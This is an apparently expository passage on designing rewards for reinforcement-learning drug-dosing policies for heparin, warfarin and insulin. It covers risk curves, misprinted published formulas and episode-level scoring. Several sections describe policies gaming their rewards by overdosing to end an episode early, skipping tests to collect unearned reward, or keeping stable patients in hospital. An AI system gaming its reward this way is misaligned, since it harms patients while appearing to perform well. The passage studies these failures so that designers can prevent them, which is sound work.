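After choosing a measurement and two limits, the designer needs a formula that turns each reading into a score. Two formulas with the same limits can train very different policies, because the formula sets how steeply the score falls at each limit, whether it keeps falling further out, and how low readings are scored relative to high ones. Each of these choices implies something about how harmful different readings are, even if the designer picked the formula for convenience.

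### The logistic band

The heparin reward of Nemati and colleagues belongs to a family that can fit any range:

r(x) = 2s(k(x − L)) − 2s(k(x − U)) − 1

Here x is the reading, and L and U are the lower and upper limits. The letter s stands for the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. As x rises past L, the first term climbs from 0 to 2 and turns the reward on. As x rises past U, the second term turns it off again. Subtracting 1 makes the result run from about −1 to about +1. The slope k sets how sharp the change is at each limit. With L = 60, U = 100 and k = 1, the values for aPTT, the scores are:

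| aPTT (seconds) | Reward |
|---|---|
| 57 | −0.905 |
| 59 | −0.462 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 63 | +0.905 |
| 80 | +1.000 |
| 97 | +0.905 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 103 | −0.905 |
| 110 | −0.9999 |
| 180 | −1.000 |

Nemati and colleagues write that the function gives the maximum reward of one when the aPTT is within the therapeutic window, but under their formula a reading exactly on a limit scores zero, and the reward exceeds 0.9 only between about 63 and 97 seconds. This probably helps, since it encourages a policy to keep patients a few seconds inside the limits. The formula also makes the score sensitive to noise near a limit. If a laboratory tested the same blood twice and got 57 and then 63 seconds, the reward would jump from −0.9 to +0.9.

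### What a flat penalty implies

Beyond about 110 seconds the score has almost nowhere left to fall, so an aPTT of 110 and one of 180 cost the same. To see why that matters, take two made-up patients. A swinging patient spends 80% of the time at 80 seconds and 20% at 180, which is a severe overdose. A steady patient stays at 59 seconds throughout, one second below the range. Their average rewards are:

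swinging: 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6

steady: −0.46

The swinging patient scores far better, although few clinicians would prefer that course to a constant near miss. The two patients' scores would be equal only if the swinging patient spent 73% of the time overdosed.

A policy must make this choice whenever a patient's response is unpredictable. Suppose a cautious dose would reliably leave the patient at 59 seconds, while a larger one would usually produce 80 seconds but sometimes 180. The larger dose has a much higher expected reward under this function.

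Nemati and colleagues aimed to maximise the fraction of time a patient spends in range. A flat penalty fits that aim, because time in range also ignores how far out a reading is, so this is more a weakness of the aim than of the formula. A figure in their paper labels the area above the range as a bleeding zone and the area below it as a stroke zone, but the reward levels off at the same penalty in both.

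A gentler slope helps only partly. With k = 0.1, a reading of 110 scores −0.48 and a reading of 180 scores −1.0, so the reward now distinguishes them. But the score at 80 seconds drops to +0.52, and the swinging patient still scores higher, at +0.22 against −0.08. Whatever the slope, the worst possible reading scores only about −1.

It is more useful to let each side have its own depth. The same formula can be written as

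r(x) = 1 − a(1 − s(k(x − L))) − b·s(k(x − U))

where a is the full penalty for being too low and b is the full penalty for being too high. Setting a = b = 2 gives back the original. To rank the steady patient above the swinging one, b would have to be greater than about 7.3. A designer who writes the reward this way has to state how much worse an overdose is than an underdose, although 110 and 180 seconds would still cost the same.

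A floor on the reward limits the effect of false readings. A blood sample drawn through a line that contains heparin can give a falsely high aPTT, and with an unbounded penalty, one such error could outweigh days of good dosing. Bounded rewards also tend to make training more stable. A sensible compromise is to let the penalty grow well past the limit and flatten it only at readings so extreme that a laboratory would repeat the test.

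### Copying a slope from one test to another

The slope k has units. For the aPTT it is 1 per second, and a designer who keeps the number while changing the measurement gets a different reward. The score at the midpoint of the range shows this most clearly. At the midpoint, the reading is (U − L)/2 above the lower limit and the same distance below the upper one. Since s(z) − s(−z) = tanh(z/2), the score there is

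r(midpoint) = 2·tanh(k(U − L)/4) − 1

For the aPTT, k(U − L)/4 is 10, and tanh(10) is almost exactly 1, so the midpoint earns +1. The INR range of 2 to 3 is only one unit wide. With k = 1, the midpoint earns 2·tanh(0.25) − 1, or −0.51. That is the highest score any INR can get, so every reading is negative:

| INR | Reward with k = 1 | Reward with k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.54 | 0 |
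| 2.1 | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| 2.5 | −0.51 | +1.00 |
| 3 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.86 | −1.00 |

The ranking is still roughly right with k = 1, since 2.5 scores best. The negative values don't matter if every course of treatment lasts equally long, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but they matter a great deal if a course can end early. The more immediate problem is that moving a patient from the edge of the range to its centre gains less than 0.03. If the designer also subtracts 0.05 for each change of dose, the policy will leave the patient at the edge.

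The reward function keeps the same shape across different units and target ranges if the product of its slope and the range's width, k(U − L), stays the same. This product is 40 for the heparin reward, so an INR range 1 unit wide needs k = 40. The product must be at least about 12 for the reward at the midpoint of the range to reach 0.99.

Changing units can cause the same mistake within a single measurement. Some countries report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and others in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and one mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. The usual range of 70 to 180 mg/dL is 3.9 to 10 mmol/L. With k = 1, a dangerously low glucose of 54 mg/dL scores −1.00, but the same level recorded as 3.0 mmol/L scores only −0.42.

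### Other shapes for the same range

He and Mintz compared three simpler formulas in their simulations of heparin dosing. The formulas are losses, which a system minimises, so each is a reward with its sign reversed. They set each patient's target range at 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal aPTT, so a normal value of 40 seconds again gives a range of 60 to 100 seconds.

The *indicator* loss is 0 inside the range and 1 outside it. The *distance to the range* is 0 inside the range and, outside it, the number of seconds beyond the nearer limit. The *distance from the midpoint* is the number of seconds from 80, even inside the range. A fourth common shape squares the distance from the midpoint, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

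A good way to compare such shapes is to calculate how many hours at one reading carry the same penalty as one hour at another. The table uses the 60 to 100 second range, with m for the midpoint, 80, and h for half the width, 20. Each penalty is relative to a reading of 80 seconds. The last column gives the number of hours at 59 seconds that carry the same penalty as one hour at 180.

| Shape | Formula for the loss | Cost at 59 s | Cost at 110 s | Cost at 180 s | Hours at 59 s per hour at 180 s |
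|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if x < L or x > U, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic band | 1 − r(x), with k = 1 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.4 |
| Distance from midpoint | \|x − m\| | 21 | 30 | 100 | 4.8 |
| Squared distance | ((x − m)/h)² | 1.10 | 2.25 | 25 | 23 |
| Distance to range | max(0, L − x, x − U) | 1 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

The swinging patient spends one hour in five at 180 seconds, so a shape ranks the steady patient higher only if its exchange rate is above 5. The squared distance and the distance to the range both meet this condition. The distance from the midpoint narrowly fails because it heavily penalises readings that are only off-centre. It gives the swinging patient 20 penalty points an hour and the steady patient 21.

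None of these exchange rates comes from evidence about bleeding and clots. Using the distance to the range assumes that harm starts at the limit and grows linearly, so 20 seconds past the limit is twice as bad as 10. Using the distance from the midpoint assumes that 65 seconds is already worse than 80. He and Mintz acknowledge that no medical evidence shows that the middle of the range is best, but argue that aiming for it leaves a margin for error.

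Their simulation supports that argument. Each simulated treatment lasted ten days. Doses came from the patient's real records for the first three days, and the algorithm chose them after that. A noisy aPTT result arrived every six hours. The algorithm planned doses using either 10 or 20 plausible versions of each patient, which differed in how fast the body cleared heparin and how strongly the aPTT responded. A simpler variant used only the best-fitting version.

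| Method | Time in range, 10 versions | Time in range, 20 versions | Time in range, single best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from midpoint | 87.7% | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Distance to range | 80.3% | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| Indicator | 59.6% | 57.5% | 36.2% |

The indicator is the only one of the three that directly measures time in range, yet minimising it produced the least time in range. A naive rule that added or removed 200 units when the aPTT was out of range did better, keeping patients in range 68.0% of the time. He and Mintz explain that neither the indicator nor the distance to the range penalises values just inside the edge, so a planner using either can leave the aPTT there, and a small error in its model of the patient then pushes the aPTT out. The indicator probably also works poorly when no dose can bring a patient into range within the planning period, because all doses then score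 the same and the planner has no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower the dose.

This is decent evidence that the best reward for training can differ from the score the designer wants to improve. But the simulated patients followed the same equations that the algorithm used for planning, so a real ward would be less predictable. The study also evaluated every loss function by time in range and average distance outside the range, not by bleeds or clots.

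### The warfarin quadratic and the direction of travel

Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas (2024), in *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing*, used a squared distance for the INR. Their reward for the period between two dosing decisions is

r = −4 × Σ ηᵗ (2.5 − INRₜ)²

where t counts the days since the last dose decision, and the reward is an average over the randomness in the patient's response. The factor of 4 scales the curve so that a day at an INR of 2 or 3 scores −1, leaving η aside. A day at 2.5 scores 0, a day at 3.5 scores −4, and a day at 5 scores −25. A person who takes no warfarin has an INR of about 1, so the penalty on the low side rarely goes beyond −9, while on the high side it can keep growing. An INR of 4 also scores −9, which means the formula treats a day of serious over-treatment as no worse than a day of no treatment at all. For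 someone at high risk of a stroke that may be fair, but the curve fixes the same rate for everyone.

The quadratic also gives a higher reward in the middle of the range than near its edges. In Petch and colleagues' work on warfarin, the reward was the same for every INR between 2 and 3. The trials behind that range compared it with lower targets, but did not test whether 2.5 is better than 2.2. A policy trained on the quadratic may therefore change the dose of a patient who is doing well at 2.1, with some risk of overshooting.

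Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues set the factor η slightly above 1 so that later days count for more. Suppose one patient's INR rises from 2.6 to 2.9 over four days, while another's falls from 2.9 to 2.6 through the same four readings. An ordinary sum gives both patients −1.20, although the first is getting worse and the second is improving. With an illustrative η of 1.1, the worsening patient scores −1.65 and the improving one −1.41.

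This effect grows with the time between tests. With η at 1.1, the last day of a one-week interval counts 1.8 times as much as the first. Clinics sometimes wait eight weeks between tests in stable patients, and over that interval the last day would count about 190 times as much. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues fixed the intervals in advance, which limits how large the weights can get. Anyone who lets the policy choose the date of the next test would need to rescale them. Their reward also uses the INR on every day between tests, which only a simulator can supply.

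Other designers reward improvement more directly. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues describe a reward by Zeng and colleagues (2022), for patients in hospital after heart-valve surgery, that is positive when the INR moves in the right direction from one day to the next and negative otherwise. For insulin, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a risk score that depends on both the glucose level and how fast it is changing. The reward is the difference in total risk between two forecasts of the next two hours, one with the chosen action and one with no action. A patient who has just eaten a large meal will have high glucose for a while whatever the policy does, and this design avoids penalizing the policy for it. However, the reward now depends on a forecasting model. If the model underestimates how far a dose will lower glucose, the policy is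 rewarded for giving too much insulin.

### When low is worse than high

The heparin and warfarin formulas are symmetric around the middle of the range, mostly for convenience. He and Mintz weighted readings above and below the range equally, though they note that the risks could differ and that a designer could weight them differently. Symmetry is hard to defend for glucose, because a large insulin dose can cause a coma within hours, whereas moderately high glucose does its damage over years. Patek, Breton and colleagues note that a fall from a nominal level of 110 mg/dL to 70 brings a significant risk of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), while an equal rise to 150 causes no great concern.

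It is harder to say exactly how much worse a low is than a high. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes the difficulty as a conflict between two goals, since a dose that prevents highs makes lows more likely. Its main reward penalises both, with larger penalties for lows, and an auxiliary reward penalises only lows. The simulations varied how much insulin patients took for each gram of carbohydrate. With too much insulin, both scores were very poor. With too little, the low-only score levelled off at zero while the main reward got worse. A separate score for lows lets a designer see whether the total improved while lows got worse, which the total alone can't show. Each plot of these results took 44,000 simulated days, far more than any patient's records could supply.

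Most designers instead build the asymmetry into one curve. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 1997:

risk(b) = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381))²

where b is glucose in mg/dL and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end, and the square then makes risk grow in both directions from the middle. *Diabetes Technology* gives the range of this score as 0 to 100, with its lowest point at 112.5 mg/dL. The stretching has the intended effect. A fall from 70 to 50 mg/dL is less than a third as large as a rise from 180 to 250, but both add about 14.7 points of risk.

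### The Magni risk function

Researchers who train insulin policies often use a related curve from a 2007 paper by Magni and colleagues:

risk(b) = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The reward is the negative of the risk, so the best possible score is zero. For a glucose of 70 mg/dL, ln 70 is 4.248, and raising it to the power 0.8353 gives 3.348. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.445, multiplying by 3.5506 gives −1.581, and ten times the square of that gives a risk of 25. The same steps for 280 mg/dL also give 25. The risk is zero where (ln b)^0.8353 equals 3.7932, at about 139 mg/dL.

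These constants are not the only ones in use. Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*, printed the same form of curve a year later with 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156 in place of 3.5506, 0.8353 and 3.7932. The choice makes a real difference to what a policy learns:

| Curve | Glucose with the lowest risk | High reading that scores as badly as 70 mg/dL |
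|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev, 1997 | 112.5 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL |
| Magni, 2008 constants | 126 mg/dL | 240 mg/dL |
| Magni, constants common in RL | 139 mg/dL | 280 mg/dL |

The curve in the last row gives a healthy glucose of 90 mg/dL a risk of 9.9, nearly three times the 3.5 it gives 180, the top of the usual range. This makes sense as a safety margin for someone taking insulin, whose glucose could easily fall from 90 to 60. But a designer who used the curve for patients taking no drug that can cause a low would be penalising normal readings with less justification.

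The asymmetry seems to work as intended. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that the Magni reward led to less hypoglycaemia than the other reward functions they tried, including time in range.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard insulin-pump controller at different glucose targets on three simulated patients. Total Magni risk was lowest with a target of 160 mg/dL, well above the risk curve's minimum at 139. The paper's learned policy did best with a target of 140. A less precise controller probably needs to aim higher because its swings would otherwise take it into the steep part of the curve, so the best average glucose under such a reward depends partly on how much the glucose varies.

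Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, compared candidate rewards before training anything. Using real records from people on a commercial automated insulin system, they totaled each reward for every patient and day and checked how the totals correlated with standard clinical measures. The Magni curve and a triangle-shaped reward had the weakest correlation with time in range. The Magni curve treats readings of 75 and 139 very differently although both are in range, so its lower correlation isn't necessarily a fault. But a team that trains on one measure and reports the other should expect the two to disagree. A reward based only on whether a reading is in range matches time in range perfectly by construction, but Beolet's team judged it too uninformative at high glucose, where it gives no credit for getting closer to the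 range.

Some designers combine a flat top with unequal slopes on either side. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the full reward of 1 to any glucose between 100 and 140 mg/dL. The reward falls faster below that range than above it, and they raised the lower edge from 80 to 100 to reduce the risk of low glucose. The reward in *GUIDE* (2026), a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes on meals and insulin, has separate pieces for low, normal and high glucose and uses the midpoint of the target range as a reference. It scores the predicted glucose at each of the next twelve five-minute steps and adds terms for behaviour, such as the timing of insulin. Each behavioural term has an upper and a lower bound, partly to prevent a policy from exploiting it.

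### Misprints in published formulas

A designer who copies the Magni formula from a paper has a fair chance of copying a mistake. The most common mistake adds a digit to the first constant, changing it from 3.5506 to 3.35506. By itself, this lowers every risk by about 11% and leaves the ranking of readings unchanged, so it matters only when the designer adds the risk to other terms.

A misplaced bracket is much more serious. Fox and colleagues printed the formula as 10 × (3.35506 × (ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)², in which 3.35506 multiplies only the logarithm term, not the whole difference. (They wrote "log", which means the natural logarithm in most programming languages.) *Robust Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2023) has the same misplaced bracket and the same constant. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* also has 3.35506 and leaves one bracket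 unclosed, so the reader has to guess where it ends.

Tang (2025), in *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning*, put the bracket in the right place but gave the wrong unit for glucose, mmol/L, when the constants fit only mg/dL. The table shows the risk each version assigns to four glucose levels.

| Version of the formula | 40 mg/dL | 70 mg/dL | 139 mg/dL | 280 mg/dL |
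|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3.35506, otherwise correct | 75 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 3.35506 and misplaced bracket | 383 | 553 | 798 | 1,087 |
| 3.35506 and glucose in mmol/L | 990 | 705 | 440 | 243 |

With the misplaced bracket, risk is lowest at about 3 mg/dL, which nobody could survive. A glucose of 40 mg/dL, low enough to cause seizures, has about half the risk of the ideal 139. A policy trained on this version would give as much insulin as it could. If the bracket is right but glucose is entered in mmol/L, risk is lowest at 139 mmol/L, or about 2,500 mg/dL, so the reward keeps improving as glucose rises through every level a clinic is likely to see. A healthy 5 mmol/L has a risk of 598, while 15 mmol/L (about 270 mg/dL) has a risk of 252.

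The code Fox and colleagues used almost certainly differs from their printed formula. Their text gives the risk as 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, which is true only of the correct formula. They also reported that their method cut the total time simulated patients spent with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6, and a reward that favoured lows could hardly have done that. Their code is public, so anyone who wants to reuse the reward can check the formula there.

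Tang's case is harder to settle from the paper alone. The notes to Tang's data table list fasting glucose in mmol/L, and the text doesn't mention converting it before computing the risk. If the program computed the risk from the mmol/L values, the system would have learned to recommend diets and exercise associated with higher glucose.

Emerson and colleagues print the reward function with the right constants and the right bracketed term, but without the minus sign. As printed, it would reward a policy for putting the patient in danger. Their results table lists negative totals, such as −22,800 for the learned policy with a target of 120 mg/dL, so their program must have included the sign.

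The Kovatchev curve has had a similar problem to the Magni curve. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) prints it with a multiplier of 15.09 outside the square. The correct value is 10 × 1.509², or 22.77, so every risk is about a third too small, though the ranking is again unchanged.

The zone reward of Lv and colleagues has a larger problem as printed. For glucose between 54 and 100 mg/dL, they define the reward as 1 − 0.201 × (100 − g)^1.622, where g is the glucose reading. From 39 up to 54, the reward is 0. A healthy reading of 90 therefore scores −7.4, while a dangerous 50 scores 0. The formula is probably missing a division by 100. If the subtracted term is divided by 100, the reward falls smoothly from 1 at 100 mg/dL to 0.5 at 70 and 0 at 54, which matches the reward for the range below. The same correction brings the formula for high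 glucose to 0.5 at 300 mg/dL, the reward they give for all higher readings.

A few lines of code can catch these errors. Before training, the designer can run the program's reward function on readings of 40, 70, 139 and 280 mg/dL, converted if necessary to the unit used in the patient data. A correct Magni reward returns about −84, −25, 0 and −25. If the scores rise or fall steadily across the four readings, a bracket or a unit is wrong. If they are positive, the minus sign is missing.

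## Scoring a whole course of treatment: early endings, missing readings and lingering

A reward function that scores every reading correctly can still train a harmful policy. The system maximises the return over a whole course of treatment, which RL researchers call an *episode*, and that return also depends on how long treatment lasts and how the designer scores the hours between tests. A policy can raise its return by ending an episode early, collecting reward for hours when nobody tested the patient, or keeping a stable patient in hospital.

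### When an early ending pays

The Magni reward is never positive, so almost every extra step lowers the total. Fox and colleagues saw that this could make a policy dangerous. Their simulator ended an episode when glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 1,000, so a policy could avoid all later penalties by driving the simulated patient past either limit.

A made-up case shows when this pays. The policy acts every five minutes with a discount factor of 0.99, so a constant cost per step, continued for ever, adds up to 100 times that cost. A patient who is hard to control has an average risk of 25 per step, for a return of −2,500. A massive insulin overdose would instead bring an hour (12 steps) at an average risk of 150, which corresponds to a glucose of about 27 mg/dL, and then the episode would end:

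−150 × (1 − 0.99¹²) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ −1,700

The overdose scores about 800 points better than continued treatment. For a patient with an average risk of 5, continued treatment loses only 500 points, so the overdose scores much worse. The overdose scores better only above an average risk of about 17, so the fault endangers the patients who are hardest to treat. It probably also matters early in training, when the policy still controls every patient's glucose badly.

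Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 points whenever glucose crossed either limit. In six simulated patients, the penalty cut catastrophic failures, which they defined as a glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% of test runs to 0.2%. The incentive to end early may not explain all of the original failures. A poorly trained policy can also overdose by accident, and the penalty discourages that too.

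The same problem occurs in robotics. Simulations of walking robots usually restart when the robot falls over, and *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that a robot with only negative rewards may do best by falling at once. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *termination bias*, and calls the opposite problem, which comes with positive rewards, *survival bias*.

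*DERAIL* (2020) contains a simple test for built-in preferences for ending early or lingering. The program can move back and forth between two states or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so a program that prefers to end early does badly in the +1 version and well in the −1 version. A similar pair of tests would show how a medical training program treats the end of an episode.

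### How large the penalty must be

If the worst possible reward is −m per step, staying at that level forever gives a total discounted reward of −m/(1 − γ). A termination penalty larger than m/(1 − γ) therefore makes ending the episode worse than any way of continuing it. The Magni risk is about 400 at a glucose of 10 mg/dL, so with γ = 0.99 the penalty should exceed about 40,000. Fox and colleagues chose 100,000, which is well above that. But the penalty is also discounted, and if the episode ends one day ahead, it shrinks to 5.5% of its full size. That is probably acceptable for insulin, which acts within hours, but it could be a problem with a slower drug.

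When Fox and colleagues later adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward. The two fixes are more alike than they look. A bonus c at each step until the episode ends at step T adds

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × c/(1 − γ)

The first part is the same for every policy. The second part is a penalty of c/(1 − γ) when the episode ends. With c = 100, that penalty is 10,000, a tenth of the original.

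Fox and colleagues reasoned that the adapted policies were already stable and no longer needed the explicit penalty, and found that returns varied less without it. The failure rate was 0% before any training on the new patient, rose to 0.5% after five rounds and ended at 0.22%. Policies trained from scratch with the full penalty failed in 0.07% of runs. Fox and colleagues suspected that the extra training had made some policies too aggressive. Removing the explicit penalty may also have contributed.

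A small test can miss failures this rare. The adapted policies failed 20 times in 9,000 ten-day runs, but a smaller test covering more than 12 years of simulated treatment found no failures. Low average risk didn't rule out failure either. When Fox and colleagues picked the version of each policy with the lowest average risk on validation data, nearly a fifth of test runs ended in failure. They reduced the failure rate to 0.07% by first rejecting any version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL.

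### Penalties in recent insulin research

Designers in 2026 still use very different penalties. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) shifted a risk curve so that glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL gets a positive reward, multiplied the positive rewards by ten, and subtracted 10,000 for an early ending. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) set the reward at ten times the difference between 100 and the Kovatchev risk, and subtracted 15,000 when glucose was 39 mg/dL or lower.

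| Study | Reward per step | Penalty applies at | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, from scratch | About −400 to 0 | Below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL | 100,000 |
| Fox and colleagues, new patient | About −300 to +100 | No explicit penalty | Equivalent to 10,000 |
| Frost and colleagues | About −120 to +51 | Below 10 or above 600 mg/dL | 10,000 |
| Sarkar | About 0 to +1,000 | 39 mg/dL or lower | 15,000 |

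The effect of a penalty depends on the size of the rewards. Sarkar's penalty is larger than that of Frost and colleagues, but if treatment continues, a policy can earn back the 15,000 points in 15 perfect steps, or 75 minutes. If the episode ends at 39 mg/dL, the loss of all future rewards is a much stronger deterrent than the penalty. A glucose of 40 mg/dL still earns about +640 per step. The policy that Sarkar trained this way had a failure rate of 2.79% in simulated adults and 4.93% in adolescents, where failure meant a glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

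*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead makes the penalty for ending early grow with the number of steps remaining. This suits episodes of fixed length, because ending on the first morning avoids more later penalties than ending on the last evening. The reward also adds a bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 per step for glucose in range, but only when the policy gives no extra insulin, food or exercise.

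The penalty for ending an episode early is easy to forget when a reward is first described in words. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) contains two such descriptions for glucose control. One says that the system must absolutely avoid any state that ends the simulation or kills the patient. The other treats the reward as a bill with charges for insulin and low glucose but none for the end of an episode, so a shorter episode costs less.

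The same problem arises with hospital records, which may stop because the patient went home or died, or because the study collected only the first 48 hours. Many programs assign a value of zero to whatever follows the last step. With a heparin reward of −1 per hour out of range, an early death then scores better than a long recovery with many hours out of range. It is safer to give each ending the value of what comes after it. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 per hour forever has a value of −100, which is a reasonable starting value for death. When a record stops only because data collection ended, the algorithm should estimate the value of the last state as if treatment had continued.

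### How one good reading can pay for hours

Heparin patients have an aPTT test every four to six hours, but Nemati and colleagues arranged their data in hourly steps. They filled the hours without a test by repeating the last known value, a method called *sample-and-hold*. They considered it the most practical method at the bedside, where a clinician also has only the last result. Repeated values are reasonable for describing a patient's state but can cause problems when used to calculate a reward.

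Suppose a patient's aPTT is 80 seconds at noon and a nurse then sets the infusion too high. The true value passes 100 seconds at 2 pm. The next test, at 6 pm, shows 130 seconds, so the nurse lowers the dose and the patient is back in range by 8 pm. The following test is at midnight.

| Period | Dose | Reward from repeated readings | Reward from true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon to 6 pm | Too high | +6 | −2 |
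| 6 pm to midnight | Corrected | −6 | +2 |

The two totals are equal, but the repeated readings give the overdose a reward and the correction a penalty. The algorithm can partly make up for this because it also counts later rewards, but the misleading rewards make learning harder.

Nemati and colleagues also describe the reward series as having missing values, so they may have scored only the hours with a real test. Computing the reward from the filled-in hourly table gives the version above. Lin, Stanley and colleagues, in *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance*, used the same aPTT reward. They also filled gaps by repeating old values (sample-and-hold), and used the training-data average where that did not apply. If that average were 80 seconds and a reward used it, an untested patient would receive the maximum reward.

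So far this is a bias rather than gaming, because in old records clinicians have already chosen the test times and a dosing policy can't change them. The bias may be uneven, since clinicians tend to test stable patients less often than unstable ones, which leaves longer gaps between their readings.

The situation changes if the system also decides when to test. Suppose a patient starts in range and has a 10% chance each hour of drifting out. The patient then stays out until a test reveals the problem and a dose change corrects it within the hour. Each hour in range is worth +1 and each hour out of range −1. Over 48 hours, the average rewards are:

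| Testing plan | Reward from repeated readings | Reward from true values |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Every six hours | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| No further tests | +1.00 | −0.63 |

Never testing again after a good result earns the highest score, but it is by far the worst plan for the patient. A policy could find this plan just by learning that lower rewards sometimes follow tests.

Scoring only the hours with a real test removes the reward for untested hours, but if every good result earns a point, the policy can collect points by repeatedly testing stable patients. It is probably better to estimate the value between tests, giving less credit as the last result gets older, and to keep the policy from controlling the test schedule until someone has checked how it would use that control.

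### What regular time steps do to a policy

The problem is wider than gaps between tests, because hospital care as a whole happens at irregular intervals. Researchers usually divide records into equal time steps and average the values within each one, which they call *binning*. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data in time and only one had explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

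Frost and colleagues first measured this problem in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for pairs in which a high glucose reading came before an increase in insulin, or a low reading before a decrease. The typical delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one, so binning usually puts the reading and the insulin change in the same time step. Researchers often match each action with readings from the previous step, so that the algorithm can't use information from the future. The reading that prompted the change then appears to follow it, and extra insulin can seem to cause high glucose. This reversal happened in more than 70% of the pairs, and wider steps made it worse.

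Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A glucose reading of 50 mg/dL and a later one of 190 mg/dL average 120 mg/dL, which earns a nearly perfect reward under most formulas in use.

Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes, using 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. The simulated clinician was a competent but imperfect policy that made decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers used its records to train three algorithms, one that imitated the clinician and two standard offline RL methods. They trained each algorithm separately on the original records and on versions with 10-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps, repeating each combination 50 times.

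- Policies trained on resampled data performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records.
- With four-hour steps, which are common in sepsis research, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from.
- Only training on the original records consistently improved both time in range and the share of episodes that ended early.
- When Frost and colleagues estimated performance from the binned records alone, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than what the policies achieved in the simulator.

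The last result is the most worrying, because 45 of the 50 reviewed studies relied entirely on estimates from old records. A team could group its data into bins, train a policy that is worse than current care, and get a favourable estimate from the same binned data.

The trial doesn't show how much harm sample-and-hold does to a heparin policy, because the simulator supplied a glucose reading every 10 minutes. It tested irregular decision times, not missing lab results. Those times were also random, whereas a real clinician acts sooner when a patient is in trouble. The 10-minute version comes closest to the heparin case because it split each long infusion into many separate decisions. Estimates from those records were fairly accurate, but the policies mostly failed to beat the simulated clinician. Frost and colleagues suggest that more decisions gave each policy more chances to reach unfamiliar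 states.

Their remedy is to keep the original times and count the length of each decision. If a dose stays in place for n steps, its value is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (value of the next state)

This is a *semi-Markov* model. An ordinary Markov model applies the same discount to the next state whether it comes ten minutes or two hours later. Petch and colleagues had already used a semi-Markov model for warfarin, where a dose can stay the same for weeks. The method is not much harder to program, and there seems to be little reason to avoid it when the records contain exact times.

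### Why a stable patient can be worth too much

Positive rewards can favour prolonging treatment rather than ending it early. If each hour in range earns +1 and γ is 0.99, staying in range for ever earns a discounted total of 100 points. Unless discharge is worth more than that, the policy scores higher by keeping the patient in hospital. A dosing system doesn't decide when to discharge patients, but sedation, fluids and ventilator settings all affect how soon they are well enough to leave.

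*medR* reports this kind of lingering in intensive-care policies trained on hand-made mixtures of survival and physiology rewards. It says the policies collected stability bonuses by keeping patients in a safe state that was not improving. The evidence is indirect, because the study did not measure how long patients would have stayed in hospital. The hand-made rewards agreed well with survival in the records but poorly with a measure of how efficiently treatment improved the patient, and some of the resulting policies got low estimated returns. Lingering is a plausible but unproven explanation for those scores.

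The alternative in *medR* rewards changes in health:

reward = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Here s is the patient's state now, s′ is the state one hour later, and Φ is a health score called a *potential*. C(a) is the cost of the treatment given, and λ sets its weight. A language model writes the detailed formula for each disease. The potential combines several measurements and includes two kinds of decay:

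- *Old readings count for less.* In the sepsis example, a reading's weight falls to 37% after six hours and 14% after twelve.
- *The whole potential shrinks over time.* It halves every 48 hours, to encourage the policy to stabilise patients early.

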